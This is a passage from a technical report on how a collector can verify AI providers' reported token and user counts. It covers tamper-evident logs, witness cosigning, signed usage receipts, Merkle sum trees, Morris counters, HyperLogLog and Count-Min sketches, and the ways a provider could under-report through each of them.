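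A collector can also use these opposite incentives by requiring providers to bill and report from the same record. If a provider can charge only for the tokens it reports, then at $10 per million tokens, hiding 400 billion tokens would cost it $4 million in sales. But this works only if the price stays fixed. Artola Velasco and colleagues describe a provider that advertises a lower price per token and makes up the difference by inflating its counts. A provider could also do the reverse, halving its counts and doubling its price, and its customers would pay the same amount. A collector could detect this by comparing token counts with the number of characters in a sample of answers, but this would check only the visible text.

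### A log that the provider can't rewrite

Once the provider has recorded a request, nobody should be able to change the record unnoticed. The oldest and simplest method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so the latest hash depends on the whole history. In the earlier example of five requests, changing the second entry from 900 tokens to 90 changes the second hash and every hash after it, so a collector that holds the fifth hash will notice the change.

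To check one request in a long chain, a customer has to follow the chain from that request to the latest hash. This would be impractical for a provider with millions of requests a day, and it would also expose other customers' entries, or at least their hashes. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted it to a log that keeps growing and called the result a history tree. In their setting, clients store events with an untrusted logger, and auditors challenge the logger to prove that it has behaved correctly.

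The provider has to give two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that a particular event is in the log, using the path of hashes from that event to the root. A consistency proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, when the auditor kept the root, h1234, and has six today. The provider supplies h56, the hash of the two new entries, and the auditor hashes h1234 and h56 together. If the result is today's root, the first four entries are the same as before. If the provider had since lowered the second entry, it would need to find another value of h56 that still gives today's root, which a good hash function makes infeasible.

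Both proofs stay short as the log grows. In benchmarks on 2009 hardware, Crosby and Wallach recorded more than 1,750 events per second and answered more than 8,000 audits per second. That logging rate is about 150 million events a day, and a provider could run several logs in parallel, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The timing of the roots matters more. A provider that hands over one root a month has a month to alter entries and rebuild the tree, but only an hour if it hands over roots hourly. Crosby and Wallach promise protection only for events that the logger recorded before it turned dishonest, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. With frequent roots, a provider that decides to cheat in December cannot rewrite November's entries unnoticed.

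### Outside witnesses

These proofs don't prevent a split view, in which the collector sees a shorter log than the customers do, because each log can be consistent with its own earlier versions.

Certificate Transparency, in use since 2013, has already had to deal with this problem. It keeps public Merkle logs of the certificates that browsers rely on to identify websites. If a log operator shows different versions to different people, their roots no longer match. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft standard for similar logs of encryption keys, calls this a "forked view" and describes it as permanent and easy to detect. It is permanent because every later root contains the earlier difference, so the operator has to keep the two versions apart forever, but detecting it still requires someone to compare the roots.

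Outside organisations called witnesses can do this automatically. Each witness stores the last root it saw from each log. When the provider publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof succeeds. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, explains that users of a log can require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof.

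The required quorum size depends on how many witnesses might cheat. If there are M witnesses and a valid root needs N signatures, any two quorums share at least 2N − M members. An honest witness never signs two conflicting versions, so the provider can't get enough signatures for both unless all the shared members are dishonest. With five witnesses, at least three would have to cheat if the quorum is four, but one might be enough if the quorum is three. For API usage, the witnesses could include the collector, a few large customers and a consumer group, so that no single interest controls the quorum.

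Witnesses don't check the content of log entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness can't tell whether the firmware (the basic software built into devices) is legitimate. Similarly, a witness would sign a usage log even if the provider had left out half its requests, as long as the provider showed everyone the same log.

Certificate Transparency deters omissions better than any usage log is likely to. Major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so a website gains nothing from an unlogged certificate. An API customer has no similar reason to reject a good answer just because the provider didn't log the request. To create a similar deterrent, the customer's software would have to reject any answer that came without a receipt showing that the request was logged.

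### Usage receipts

A usage receipt is a signed statement of what one request consumed. It should contain a request number, the time, the model name and the count for each type of token. It does not need to contain the prompt or the answer, but it can include a hash of each so that the customer can later prove which text the receipt refers to.

The usage records that Ansari describes already contain most of the numbers, but a number in an ordinary reply is weak evidence because the customer could have edited it. The provider's signature makes such edits detectable. If a signed receipt for 1,200 tokens has no matching entry in the log, the customer can take it to the collector.

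The entry is usually not in the log yet when the provider answers, so the receipt contains a promise to add it within a set time, such as an hour. The customer's software waits for the next witnessed root and then asks for an inclusion proof. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that this is one way newer transparency logs differ from Certificate Transparency, where browsers accept the signed promise. Checking the proof is safer for usage records, because a provider that intends to under-report would readily sign promises that nobody checks.

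A provider could answer some requests without issuing receipts, leaving the customer with no proof of where the answers came from. Numbering each customer's requests lets the customer see that a receipt is missing, but doesn't prove it to a third party. If the customer pays only for numbered receipts, the provider loses the income from any request it hides.

The idea of counting visits with evidence from visitors goes back to the metering schemes that Moni Naor and Benny Pinkas published in 1998. They were concerned about websites that exaggerated their audience to advertisers. An audit agency gave each visitor a secret value, and each visit passed a piece of information to the site. Once a site had enough pieces, for example from 1,000 different visitors, it could combine them into a proof that it had at least that many visitors. It could not have computed this proof from 999 pieces. But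 a collector worried about under-reporting needs to know that a provider had no more usage than it declared, and the provider can throw evidence away. In a scheme for API usage, customers therefore have to keep the evidence themselves.

### Adding up the receipts in a Merkle sum tree

The collector can't add up every receipt from millions of customers, and customers may not want it to see their receipts. A Merkle sum tree lets each customer check that the published total includes their own usage. It is a Merkle tree in which every node also stores the sum of the amounts below it.

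Cryptographers developed sum trees for cryptocurrency exchanges, which may try to look solvent by understating what they owe depositors. A check against this is called a proof of liabilities. DAPOL, a 2020 design by Konstantinos Chalkias and colleagues, hides individual balances, and Yan Ji and Chalkias generalised it in 2021. They note that it suits any total an organisation has no interest in raising. A provider reporting API usage to a collector is in that position.

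Suppose four customers, A, B, C and D, used 120, 80, 300 and 500 units in a month. The provider pairs A with B, which gives 200, and C with D, which gives 800. The root records the total, 1,000. To check its entry, C adds up its own receipts and gets 300. The provider gives C the amount and hash for D, and the amount and hash for the pair A and B. C calculates 300 + 500 = 800 and 800 + 200 = 1,000, recomputes the hashes at each step, and compares the result with the root that the witnesses signed.

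If the provider leaves C out, the root falls to 700, but the provider can't show C any path from an entry of 300 to that root. If it enters C with 30 units, the root is 730, and C sees that the entry doesn't match its receipts. In both cases, only C can detect the understatement.

The hash has to cover each customer's amount separately. Some early designs hashed only the combined total of each pair along with the two customers' hashes, which let a provider understate the total. If A used 120 and B used 80, the provider could report a combined total of 120 instead of 200 by telling A that B had used nothing and telling B that A had used 40. A would calculate 120 + 0, B would calculate 80 + 40, and both would get the same total and the same hash. If the hash covers both amounts, the provider has to commit to one figure for each customer, and at least one of them will see that their usage was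 understated.

A plain sum tree also reveals too much, since C learns that D, a possible competitor, used 500 units. DAPOL therefore replaces the amounts with commitments that can be combined. From commitments to 300 and 500, anyone can compute a commitment to 800 without learning either number. Customers can still follow the sums to the root, but only the total is public.

However, hiding the amounts makes another fraud possible. The provider could invent a fifth customer with −400 units. The total would fall from 1,000 to 600, yet A, B, C and D would all find their correct amounts in the tree. In a plain tree, someone would see the negative amount next to their own branch, but a commitment hides the minus sign. The provider therefore has to attach a range proof, a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden amount lies between zero and some maximum.

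With these proofs, the published total can't be smaller than the combined usage of the customers who have checked their entries. If only A and D check, the collector knows that the total is at least 620. It learns nothing about B's and C's usage, because the provider could have entered zero for them.

### How many customers need to check

The sampling rule also gives the probability that at least one omitted customer notices. The share of customers who check replaces the share of false items, and the number of customers left out replaces the number of draws. If 1% of customers check and the provider leaves out 100, the probability is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If 3% check, it is about 95%. But if the provider can hide the same amount of usage by leaving out only ten larger customers, the probability is less than 10% when 1% check. Large customers probably check more often than small ones,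 since their finance departments already compare invoices with their own records, but nobody has measured this for AI services.

This calculation assumes that the provider can't predict who will check. If customers have to request their proofs, the provider soon learns which customers never do and can leave their usage out of the total. It would be safer to send every customer a proof with each bill and have their software check it automatically. Someone other than the provider should write that software, because the provider's own version could report that a proof is valid when it isn't.

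Repeated checks help only if different customers do the checking. A provider that left out the same 100 customers for a year would almost certainly be caught if a new 1% of customers checked each month, but the chance of detection would stay at 63% if the same 1% always checked. The collector can avoid this problem by choosing the customers itself each month, for instance from payment records, and asking them to compare their receipts with the tree.

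Collusion is harder to deal with. A customer cares about its own bill but has little reason to care whether the collector's total is right. D could agree to an entry of 100 units instead of 500 in return for a discount. The total at the root would then be 600, and the other three customers' checks would succeed. Crosby and Wallach don't solve this problem either, because they assume that a log's clients are honest. The collector would need outside evidence of D's real usage, such as D's payments or internal logs.

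Other customers have no bill to compare. Reuters reports in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from customers who paid by usage, and $789 million came from subscriptions. Subscribers who pay a fixed monthly amount have less reason to keep receipts, and users of a free service have even less. The provider's software could issue receipts to all of them, but very few would look at them.

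Even if every customer checked their own usage, the provider's internal use would be left out. When a provider's employees or agents use its own model, the provider is also the customer, so no outsider holds a receipt. ARI's proposals on automated research are also meant to reveal this use, which could be very large. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion total went on training, research and internal use, but the filing doesn't list internal use separately.

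A provider could record its internal requests in the same witnessed log, which would prevent it from altering the records later. If it kept the requests out of the log, the main evidence of them would be the chip-hours they consumed.

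## Approximate counters and sketches

A provider that logs every request can count tokens exactly. Some algorithms use less memory but introduce a small error. A probabilistic counter estimates how many events have happened, and a sketch is a small data structure that gives approximate answers about a large stream of data, such as how many distinct users it contains.

The oldest of these algorithms, which Robert Morris published in 1978, can count to 10^12 with an error of about 1% using 17 bits of memory. An exact counter needs 40 bits, but the difference is trivial on a server. A provider that kept a separate counter for each of a billion customers would save less than 3 gigabytes by using Morris's algorithm. Training compute doesn't need approximation either, since an exact counter that goes up to 10^26 fits in 11 bytes.

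Approximate totals are also harder to check. If a Merkle sum tree held estimates, a customer who had receipts for 300 units but found an entry of 294 couldn't tell whether the difference came from estimation error or the provider's dishonesty. Exact totals are therefore normally better for tokens and FLOP.

Approximation is more useful when a collector wants to know how many different people use several providers, or which customers use the most, without obtaining full customer lists. It can also help on a device with very little memory, such as a meter built into a chip.

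### Counting events with a Morris counter

A Morris counter stores a number X that starts at zero and grows roughly with the logarithm of the true count, N. In the simplest version, each event raises X by one with probability 1/2^X, and the estimate of N is 2^X − 1. The first event always raises X to 1, so the estimate is 1. The second event raises X to 2 with probability 1/2, so the estimate is then either 3 or 1, with an average equal to the true count of 2.

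Individual estimates are poor, because this version can only give 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Its standard error, a measure of the typical error, is about 71% of the count. Morris reduced the error by using a base closer to 1. X now rises with probability 1/(1 + a)^X, and the estimate is

((1 + a)^X − 1) / a.

Whenever X rises, the estimate goes up by (1 + a)^X. This happens with probability 1/(1 + a)^X, so each event adds one to the estimate on average. After N events, the variance of the estimate is aN(N − 1)/2 (Nelson and Yu, *Optimal Bounds for Approximate Counting*, 2020), so the standard error is about √(a/2) of the count. With a = 0.0002, that is 1%. When the count reaches 10^12, X is about 95,600, which fits in 17 bits. Averaging copies of the simplest version would also reduce the error, but reaching 1% would take about 5,000 copies.

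If a provider kept a million of these counters, each with a standard error of 1%, the worst would probably be off by about 5%. Nelson and Yu show how to make large errors very rare with little extra memory, but their version of the Morris counter also needs an exact counter for small totals. With a = 0.0002, that exact counter would count up to 40,000 and take another 16 bits, so most of the memory saving would disappear.

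Morris counters are most useful when a system needs a huge number of them. Morris needed 17,576, one for every three-letter combination in a spellchecker. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, uses approximate counters to track how often programs request each item, so it can discard the least used ones.

A Morris counter might also benefit a meter on a chip by reducing wear on flash memory, which wears out as a device rewrites it. The counter changes its stored number only about 95,600 times while counting 10^12 events. *Probabilistic Counters for Privacy Preserving Data Aggregation* (Bojko, Grining and Klonowski, 2026) mentions a 2011 proposal to use Morris counters in flash memory.

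Two Morris counters can merge into one that behaves as if it had counted both streams. This works for API requests as long as only one company counts each request, but not for users, because the same person may have accounts with both providers.

### Counting distinct users with HyperLogLog

HyperLogLog estimates how many distinct users appear in a stream. It hashes each user to a string of bits that look random. About half of all hashes start with 1, a quarter start with 01, and about one in a million starts with 19 zeros followed by a 1. If the most zeros at the start of any hash among a provider's users is 19, the provider probably has about a million users. The same user always produces the same hash, so repeat visits don't affect the estimate.

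A single run of zeros is an unreliable guide, because one unusual hash can more than double the estimate. HyperLogLog therefore divides the users among m small stored numbers, called registers, and combines the results. The software handles each user in four steps, as Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues describe in *HyperLogLog*:

1. It hashes the user's identifier.
2. It uses the first b bits of the hash to choose one of m = 2^b registers.
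3. It finds the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits.
4. If this position is higher than the number in the register, it replaces that number.

Suppose there are four registers and a user's hash begins 100001. The first two bits, 10, select the third register. In the remaining bits, 0001, the first 1 is in the fourth position, so the register changes to 4 unless it already holds 4 or more.

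If the registers hold M1 to Mm, the estimated number of distinct users is

α × m² / (2^−M1 + 2^−M2 + … + 2^−Mm),

where α is a constant of about 0.72 that corrects a bias. The formula uses a harmonic mean, which limits the effect of any one unusually high register.

With m registers, the standard error is about 1.04/√m, which is 0.8% for 16,384 registers. At six bits each, they take up about 12 kilobytes. If the true number is 750 million, about two thirds of estimates should be within 6 million of it and 95% within 12 million. Flajolet and colleagues tested a smaller sketch with 2,048 registers on 458 pieces of a text file, of about 40,000 lines each, and found errors close to the 2% their theory predicted.

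The formula needs correcting for very small and very large numbers of users. With 16,384 registers, an empty sketch would give an estimate of about 11,800 users, so for small lists the software uses the number of empty registers instead. For large lists, some users will share a hash because a 32-bit hash has only about 4.3 billion possible values. 750 million users would have only about 688 million different hashes, so a provider that forgot to correct for this would report 8% too few users. A 64-bit hash practically removes the problem.

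### Two providers with users in common

A sketch is useful when a collector wants to combine several providers' figures. A provider doesn't need one to count its own users, because a list of 600 million eight-byte identifiers takes less than 5 gigabytes and the provider has to keep account records anyway.

Suppose provider A has 600 million users, provider B has 400 million, and 250 million people use both. Adding the two totals gives 1 billion, but the number of different people is 750 million. The collector can tell from the two totals only that this number is between 600 million (if all of B's users also use A) and 1 billion (if nobody uses both).

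If each provider supplies a HyperLogLog sketch, the collector can merge them by keeping the higher number for each register. If a register holds 15 in A's sketch and 18 in B's, it holds 18 in the merged sketch, just as it would if a single sketch had covered both lists. Someone who uses both providers produces the same number in the same register each time, so the merged sketch counts them once. With 16,384 registers, the merged sketch would estimate the true count of 750 million with a standard error of about 6 million.

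The collector can also estimate the overlap as 600 + 400 − 750 = 250 million. This figure is less reliable because it combines the errors of three estimates, and it could easily be off by 8 million. If only 5 million people used both providers, the overlap would be too small to measure this way.

Merging works only if both providers use the same hash function, as *HyperLogLog (HLL) Security* (2020) points out. With different hash functions, shared users would be counted twice, and the merged estimate would return to about 1,000 million. The providers can use different numbers of registers, though. *New cardinality estimation algorithms for HyperLogLog sketches* (2017) shows how to reduce a larger sketch to the size of a smaller one, with the same result as if it had been built at that size.

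The providers can easily agree on a hash function, but they also need a common identifier for each user, which real accounts seldom supply. A person might register with A using a work email address and with B using a phone number. Even if they give both providers the same address, a capital letter changes the hash unless both convert addresses to a standard form. If the identifiers matched for only 100 million of the 250 million shared users, the merged estimate would be about 900 million, which is 150 million too high. That error is about 25 times the sketch's standard error, so adding registers would hardly help.

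Users are even harder to identify when they reach a model through an API. The provider's customer is usually a company, and people who use that company's app may have no account with the provider. When a customer buys access through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company may hold the account instead of the model's developer. The choice of identifier can also lower the user count. A firm with 10,000 employees counts as one user if the provider hashes the name of each business customer, but as 10,000 if it hashes each employee's login.

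Counting business customers is more promising, because many countries give companies a registration number that all providers could use. The collector would still need a rule for subsidiaries, and the result would be a number of companies, not people. That may be enough for the EU AI Act's count of registered business users.

### Finding the heaviest users with a Count-Min sketch

Unlike HyperLogLog, the Count-Min sketch can estimate how much any one customer used, if the collector knows that customer's identifier. *An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced it as a grid of totals with d rows and w columns. Each row has its own hash function, which assigns every customer to one cell in that row. When a customer uses 900 tokens, the software adds 900 to that customer's cell in every row. To estimate a customer's usage, the software takes the smallest total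 among that customer's cells.

The four customers in the sum tree example, A, B, C and D, used 120, 80, 300 and 500 units. In a grid with two rows, C might share a cell with D in one row and with B in the other. C's cells would then hold 800 and 380, so the estimate for C would be 380, which is 80 too high.

If the sketch is used honestly, its estimate is never too low. Each of C's cells contains all of C's usage plus the usage of any customers who share the cell, and nobody's usage is negative. Refunds don't change this as long as no customer's net total falls below zero. If net totals can be negative, Cormode and Muthukrishnan take the median of the cells instead of the smallest, and the estimate can then be too high or too low.

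The size of the grid determines how far the estimate can be too high. The provider chooses ε, the largest acceptable error as a share of all customers' combined usage, and δ, the acceptable probability of a larger error. The grid then needs

w = e/ε columns and d = ln(1/δ) rows,

both rounded up, where e is about 2.718. With w columns, other customers add on average no more than 1/w of the combined usage to any given cell, which is ε/e. A quantity that can't be negative exceeds e times its average with a probability of at most 1/e. The estimate is off by more than ε only if this happens in all d rows, and the probability of that is at most (1/e)^d, which is no more than δ.

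Suppose a provider serves a trillion tokens and chooses ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001. The grid needs 27,183 columns and 7 rows, which take about 1.5 megabytes at eight bytes per cell. The estimate for a given customer is no more than 100 million tokens too high, with a probability of at least 99.9%. For a customer who used 5 billion tokens, that error is up to 2%. But a customer who used 1,000 tokens might appear to have used tens of millions, so the sketch is suitable only for large customers.

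To find those customers, the software also keeps a short list of candidates and an exact running total of usage. After each request, it estimates the customer's usage and adds them to the list if the estimate exceeds a chosen share of the total, such as 0.1%. It drops customers whose share later falls below this level. The list includes every heavy user, because a customer's share can rise only when that customer makes a request, and the software checks the share after every request. At most 1,000 customers can each account for over 0.1% of usage, so the list stays short, although it may include a few customers just below the level.

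A provider with a billing database could find its heaviest customers exactly by sorting them. As with HyperLogLog, the advantage of the sketch is that it can be combined with those of other providers. If providers use the same grid size and hash functions, the collector can add their grids cell by cell and estimate each customer's total usage across providers. It doesn't need full customer lists, because a customer responsible for more than 0.1% of the combined usage must exceed 0.1% at one or more providers and will therefore be on at least one short list. The providers would have to measure usage in the same unit, such as characters, and again need a common identifier for each customer.

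Chance can make the sketch's figure too high but not too low, which helps a collector worried about under-reporting. If D's receipts add up to 500 units and the sketch gives 420, the provider must have left out some of D's usage or altered the grid. Morris counters and HyperLogLog can err in both directions, so a provider could blame a moderately low figure on bad luck.

| Method | Question it answers | Error | How to merge two providers' figures | What the collector sees |
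|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counter | How many events were there? | None | Add the totals | The total |
| Morris counter | About how many events were there? | √(a/2), or 1% with a = 0.0002, in either direction | Combine the counters, or add the estimates | One small number |
| HyperLogLog | How many distinct users were there? | 1.04/√m, or 0.8% with 16,384 registers, in either direction | Keep the higher number in each register; needs the same hash function and user identifiers | The registers, but no list of users |
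| Count-Min | How much did a particular customer use? | Never too low; too high by more than ε of combined usage with probability at most δ | Add the cells; needs the same grid size, hash functions and customer identifiers | A grid of totals, and the usage of any customer it can look up |

All these figures cover only the events that the provider's software passes to the counter. The error bounds also assume honest operation. *Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures* (Filić, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2022) cautions that researchers usually prove such bounds for inputs that nobody has chosen maliciously.

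### How private the counters are

A sketch contains no list of users, so a provider might assume that it is safe to publish. Bojko and colleagues prove a limited version of this claim for two simple counters, the Morris counter with base 2 and the MaxGeo counter. The MaxGeo counter works like a single HyperLogLog register but uses fresh random numbers instead of hashes. For each event, it in effect tosses a coin until the first head, and it stores the highest number of tosses so far.

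They use a standard definition called differential privacy. It compares two sets of events that are identical except that one contains an extra event. A counter is differentially private if, for any group of possible results,

P(result with the event) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. Here ε and δ measure the loss of privacy and have nothing to do with the Count-Min sketch. When both are small, someone who sees the counter learns almost nothing about whether the extra event happened.

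Bojko and colleagues prove that for a Morris counter that has recorded n events, ε is at most −ln(1 − 16/n), or roughly 16/n, with δ below 0.00033. With 200 events, ε is about 0.083, so leaving δ aside, one event changes the probability of any result by at most about 9%. The MaxGeo counter has a similar guarantee, which requires at least 28 events for ε = 0.5 and the same δ. The randomness that makes these counters inaccurate also protects privacy, so they need no added noise.

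Privacy is weaker for very small counts, but whoever runs the counter can start it with artificial events and subtract them from the estimate afterwards. For the Morris counter, 24 artificial events keep ε at or below 1 no matter how few real events follow.

The guarantees in these proofs fit provider reporting poorly because they protect a single event, such as one API request, whereas a customer may make thousands. The usual way to extend them to several events multiplies δ by at least the number of events, so with δ = 0.00033 it gives no guarantee for a customer with more than about 3,000 requests. Bojko and colleagues also prove that δ shrinks as the total count grows, which would help a large provider, but they don't give the constants needed to calculate it.

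The proofs also assume that a trusted server sees the raw data and publishes the counter only once, at the end. Privacy loss adds up if a provider publishes new figures about the same events every month. Anyone who could watch the counter between events might see it rise and know that an event had just happened.

The Morris result covers only the base-2 counter, which has a standard error of 71%. The version with 1% error records small counts almost exactly. After ten events, X is 10 with about 99% probability, so the counter would reveal whether the tenth event took place.

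A provider can get the same protection more accurately by keeping an exact count and adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, a common method in differential privacy. According to the comparison by Bojko and colleagues, noise that gives an ε of 16/n has a standard error of about 9%. They argue that the Morris counter saves memory. In their example, a survey in which 100 million people answer 100 yes-or-no questions would take about 2,658 bits in total with exact counters and about 473 with Morris counters. On any ordinary computer, saving 273 bytes hardly justifies an error eight times as large.

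Bojko and colleagues extend their MaxGeo result to HyperLogLog by treating the hashes as random. But to a collector that knows the hash function, the sketch is deterministic, and they acknowledge that no deterministic algorithm can provide meaningful differential privacy.

Suppose the collector wants to know whether Ana uses provider A. It hashes her email address and finds that she would have raised a certain register to at least 20. If that register holds 17, she isn't in the sketch under that address, but if it holds exactly 20, she may well be. The collector learns little about most people this way, because their hashes correspond to low numbers that other users will have exceeded, but the test works for the few whose numbers are high. The providers could add a secret key to the hash function and keep it from the collector. But they would all need the same key for their sketches to be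 merged, and each could then run the test on the others' sketches. *An Effective and Differentially Private Protocol for Secure Distributed Cardinality Estimation* (2023) addresses this by combining encrypted merging with differential privacy.

A Count-Min sketch reveals the most about the largest customers, because its estimates are most accurate for them. Anyone with the hash functions and a company's identifier can estimate that company's usage, which is commercially sensitive for both the company and its provider.

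Even where differential privacy holds, it hides individual events but not the total. It would therefore do little for a provider that is reluctant to report its usage because the figure tracks its revenue, since any estimate accurate enough for the collector would also be useful to a competitor.

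## Proving that a sketch was computed honestly

Most research on interference with sketches concerns an outsider who chooses what goes into a sketch while the software runs correctly. A provider that reports its own usage also runs the software, so it can change the sketch directly or decide which events the software processes. Defences against outsiders do little to stop this.

### Outsiders who choose the inputs

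An outsider might be a customer hiding how many accounts it has opened, or a rival trying to push a provider's user count over a legal limit. HyperLogLog estimates the number of users from the longest runs of leading zeros in their hashes, so someone who knows the hash function can pick identifiers that don't change the estimate. Reviriego and Ting (2020) point out in *Security of HyperLogLog (HLL) Cardinality Estimation* that an identifier can raise a register no higher than 1 if the part of its hash that sets the register's value starts with a 1. In a sketch with many users, every register is already at 1 or higher, so these identifiers have no effect. Half of all identifiers have such a hash, so an attacker can easily find them by trial and error.

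The attacker doesn't need to know the hash function if it can add items to a copy of the sketch and watch the estimate. Reviriego and Ting tried this on the Redis database. They added 250,000 distinct items one at a time, kept those that left the estimate unchanged, and repeated the process with the kept items. This left 74,390 items that Redis counted as 15,780.

An attacker can also keep only the items that raise the estimate. *HyperLogLog (HLL) Security* describes a test on Presto, another database, in which 4,134 items gave an estimate of 98,723. The items came from a list of 100,000 and included nearly all those that had set a register, so they produced almost the same sketch as the full list.

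Kenneth Paterson and Mathilde Raynal published further attacks on HyperLogLog in 2021. According to *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ahmadian and Cohen, 2024), the earlier attacks needed many queries that depended on one another. Ahmadian and Cohen's attack sends all its queries in one batch. The attacker asks for estimates of many random subsets of a fixed list of users, then scores each user by the estimates for the subsets that included them. Users who tend to appear in subsets with low estimates probably have hashes that add little to the estimate. With about four queries per register, the attack consistently produced lists that a widely used version of HyperLogLog overestimated or underestimated by 40%.

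A better estimator would help only up to a point. Ahmadian and Cohen show that for a sketch with k registers, roughly k² queries are enough to defeat any estimator, if each batch of queries can depend on earlier answers. *One Attack to Rule Them All* (Cohen, 2024) extends this to every sketch that can be merged, although some designs may take about k⁴ queries. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) notes that known defences also last for about k² queries, so the limit is tight. With 16,384 registers, k² is about 270 million. A collector that publishes one estimate a month gives an outsider far too few answers for such an attack. The danger is greater if outsiders can build their own copy of the sketch with the same hash function.

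*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem as a game. In each round, the adversary adds an item, the algorithm updates its estimate, and the adversary sees the result before choosing the next item. The adversary wins if the estimate ever falls outside the promised error. One of the paper's defences, sketch switching, keeps several sketches with independent random choices. The algorithm publishes a rounded estimate from one sketch and changes the published figure only when the estimate has grown by a set percentage. It then switches to a fresh sketch, about which the adversary has learned nothing.

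This works because a count that only grows can't change by a large percentage very often. A count that rises from 1 to 750 million in steps of 5% changes about 420 times, so even a separate 12-kilobyte sketch for each step would take only about 5 megabytes. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues have versions that use less memory, including one that needs almost no extra memory if the adversary can't break standard cryptography. Robustness is much harder to achieve when items can also leave the count. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) reports that, for many statistics, the usual kind of sketch for such data needs so much memory that it is no longer compact.

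Some attacks work without seeing any of the sketch's answers. *Enhancing Resiliency of Sketch-based Security via LSB Sharing-based Dynamic Late Merging* (Yang, Mirnajafizadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one against relatives of the Count-Min sketch that save memory by using 8-bit cells. In a simulated network, an attacker filled half of the 155,000 cells by sending 256 packets in each of about 108,000 separate streams, and errors grew at least sevenfold. A provider can avoid this attack by using full-size cells, which it has ample memory for.

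The simplest defence against outsiders is a secret key. Filić and colleagues replace the ordinary hash function with one that nobody can compute without the key. They prove that this protects Bloom filters and a version of Cuckoo filters, which both check approximately whether an item is on a list. The protection holds even if an attacker can read the filter's memory, as long as the key stays secret. Their proofs don't cover HyperLogLog, but the same idea would stop an outsider from working out which identifiers affect a register.

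All these defences assume that the software follows its instructions. Even the strongest adversary in Woodruff and Zhou's survey, which can see the algorithm's memory and random numbers, can influence the result only by choosing the data. A provider, by contrast, can write any number into the memory.

### A lowered sketch looks honest

Suppose a provider has 600 million users and subtracts one from each of the 16,384 registers in its HyperLogLog sketch. A register that held 16 used to add 2^−16 to the denominator of the formula and now adds 2^−15, which is twice as much. Every other term doubles too, so the estimate falls by exactly half, to about 300 million.

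A collector might hope to find something odd in the pattern of the registers. With n users spread over m registers, the probability that a given register holds k or less is very nearly

e^(−n / (m × 2^k)).

Subtracting one from each register replaces k with k + 1 in this formula, and halving n has the same effect. In an honest sketch of 600 million users, about 57% of registers hold 16 or less. After the subtraction, about 57% hold 15 or less, as in an honest sketch of 300 million users. The proportions match for every k, and the registers are practically independent of one another, so no statistical test on the sketch alone can distinguish the altered sketch from an honest one of half as many users.

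Merging the sketch with another provider's doesn't help much either. In the earlier example of providers A and B, lowering each of A's registers by one would cut the merged estimate from 750 million people to 575 million and the estimated overlap from 250 million to 125 million. Leaving out a random half of A's users would produce the same estimates. Comparing individual registers might still reveal the change, because where the same person set a register at both providers, the two numbers should match, but A's would be one lower. A could avoid this mismatch by instead leaving out a random half of its users before building the sketch.

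A Count-Min sketch gives the collector slightly more to check, because each row counts all usage once and so every row must add up to the same total. A provider that lowers a cell in only one row is easy to catch. But if it subtracts 500 units of customer D's usage from D's cell in every row and from the reported total, the result is exactly the sketch it would have had without those 500 units. The collector can't detect this from the sketch alone, though D's receipts could expose it.

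### Who controls the random choices

A secret key doesn't stop a provider from editing registers, because subtracting one from each requires no hashing. The key also lets the provider cheat more subtly, by computing every user's hash, finding the users who set each register and leaving them out. On average, about 1.44 users share the highest value in a register, so a provider with 600 million users would have to omit only about 24,000 of them, or 0.004%, to lower every register by at least one. The estimate would fall by at least half, but the provider's total token count would hardly change. A collector that later recomputed the sketch from the remaining users would get the same result.

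A provider that chooses the key could also try 1,000 keys and use the one that gives the lowest estimate. With a standard error of 0.8%, that estimate would typically be about 2.6% too low. The provider might stay below a threshold this way without changing a register or omitting a user.

Reviriego and Ting suggest keeping two sketches, one with a secret random value in its hash function and a public one without it. The public sketch can be merged with others, and a large gap between the two estimates reveals an attack. With 1,024 registers in each sketch, they set the alarm at a difference of 23%. This works against an outsider who can target only the public sketch, but a provider that lowers both estimates equally won't trigger the alarm.

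The collector can do better by having the key chosen after each provider has committed to its user list. At the end of the month, every provider publishes the Merkle root of its list. All the providers then use as their key the next number from a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly issues unpredictable random numbers. Because they share a key, they can still merge their sketches, but none of them could have known which 24,000 users to leave out when it published its root. This doesn't stop a provider from leaving out half its users at random before it publishes the root.

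Morris counters depend on random choices even more heavily. In the earlier example, a trillion requests raised the stored number X to about 95,600. If a provider subtracts about 3,470 from X, the estimate falls to 500 billion. The collector sees only X, and any whole number in that range could be an honest result.

The provider could also run the counter honestly 100 times and report the lowest result, which would typically be about 2.5% below the true count. It might even show the collector a complete and genuine record of the random choices behind that run.

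To prevent this, the collector needs random values that the provider can't choose. They could come from a beacon or from a verifiable random function, which is a keyed function that gives one random-looking result for each input and a proof that the result is correct. If the provider has to fix its key in advance, it can't keep trying new keys until it gets a convenient result.

But a provider that holds the key still knows the results before it records the events. Suppose the result for each request depends on the request's identifier. Once X corresponds to 500 billion requests, only about one request in 100 million raises it. The provider could process another 500 billion, omit from its records only the 5,000 or so that would have raised X, and report half its true total.

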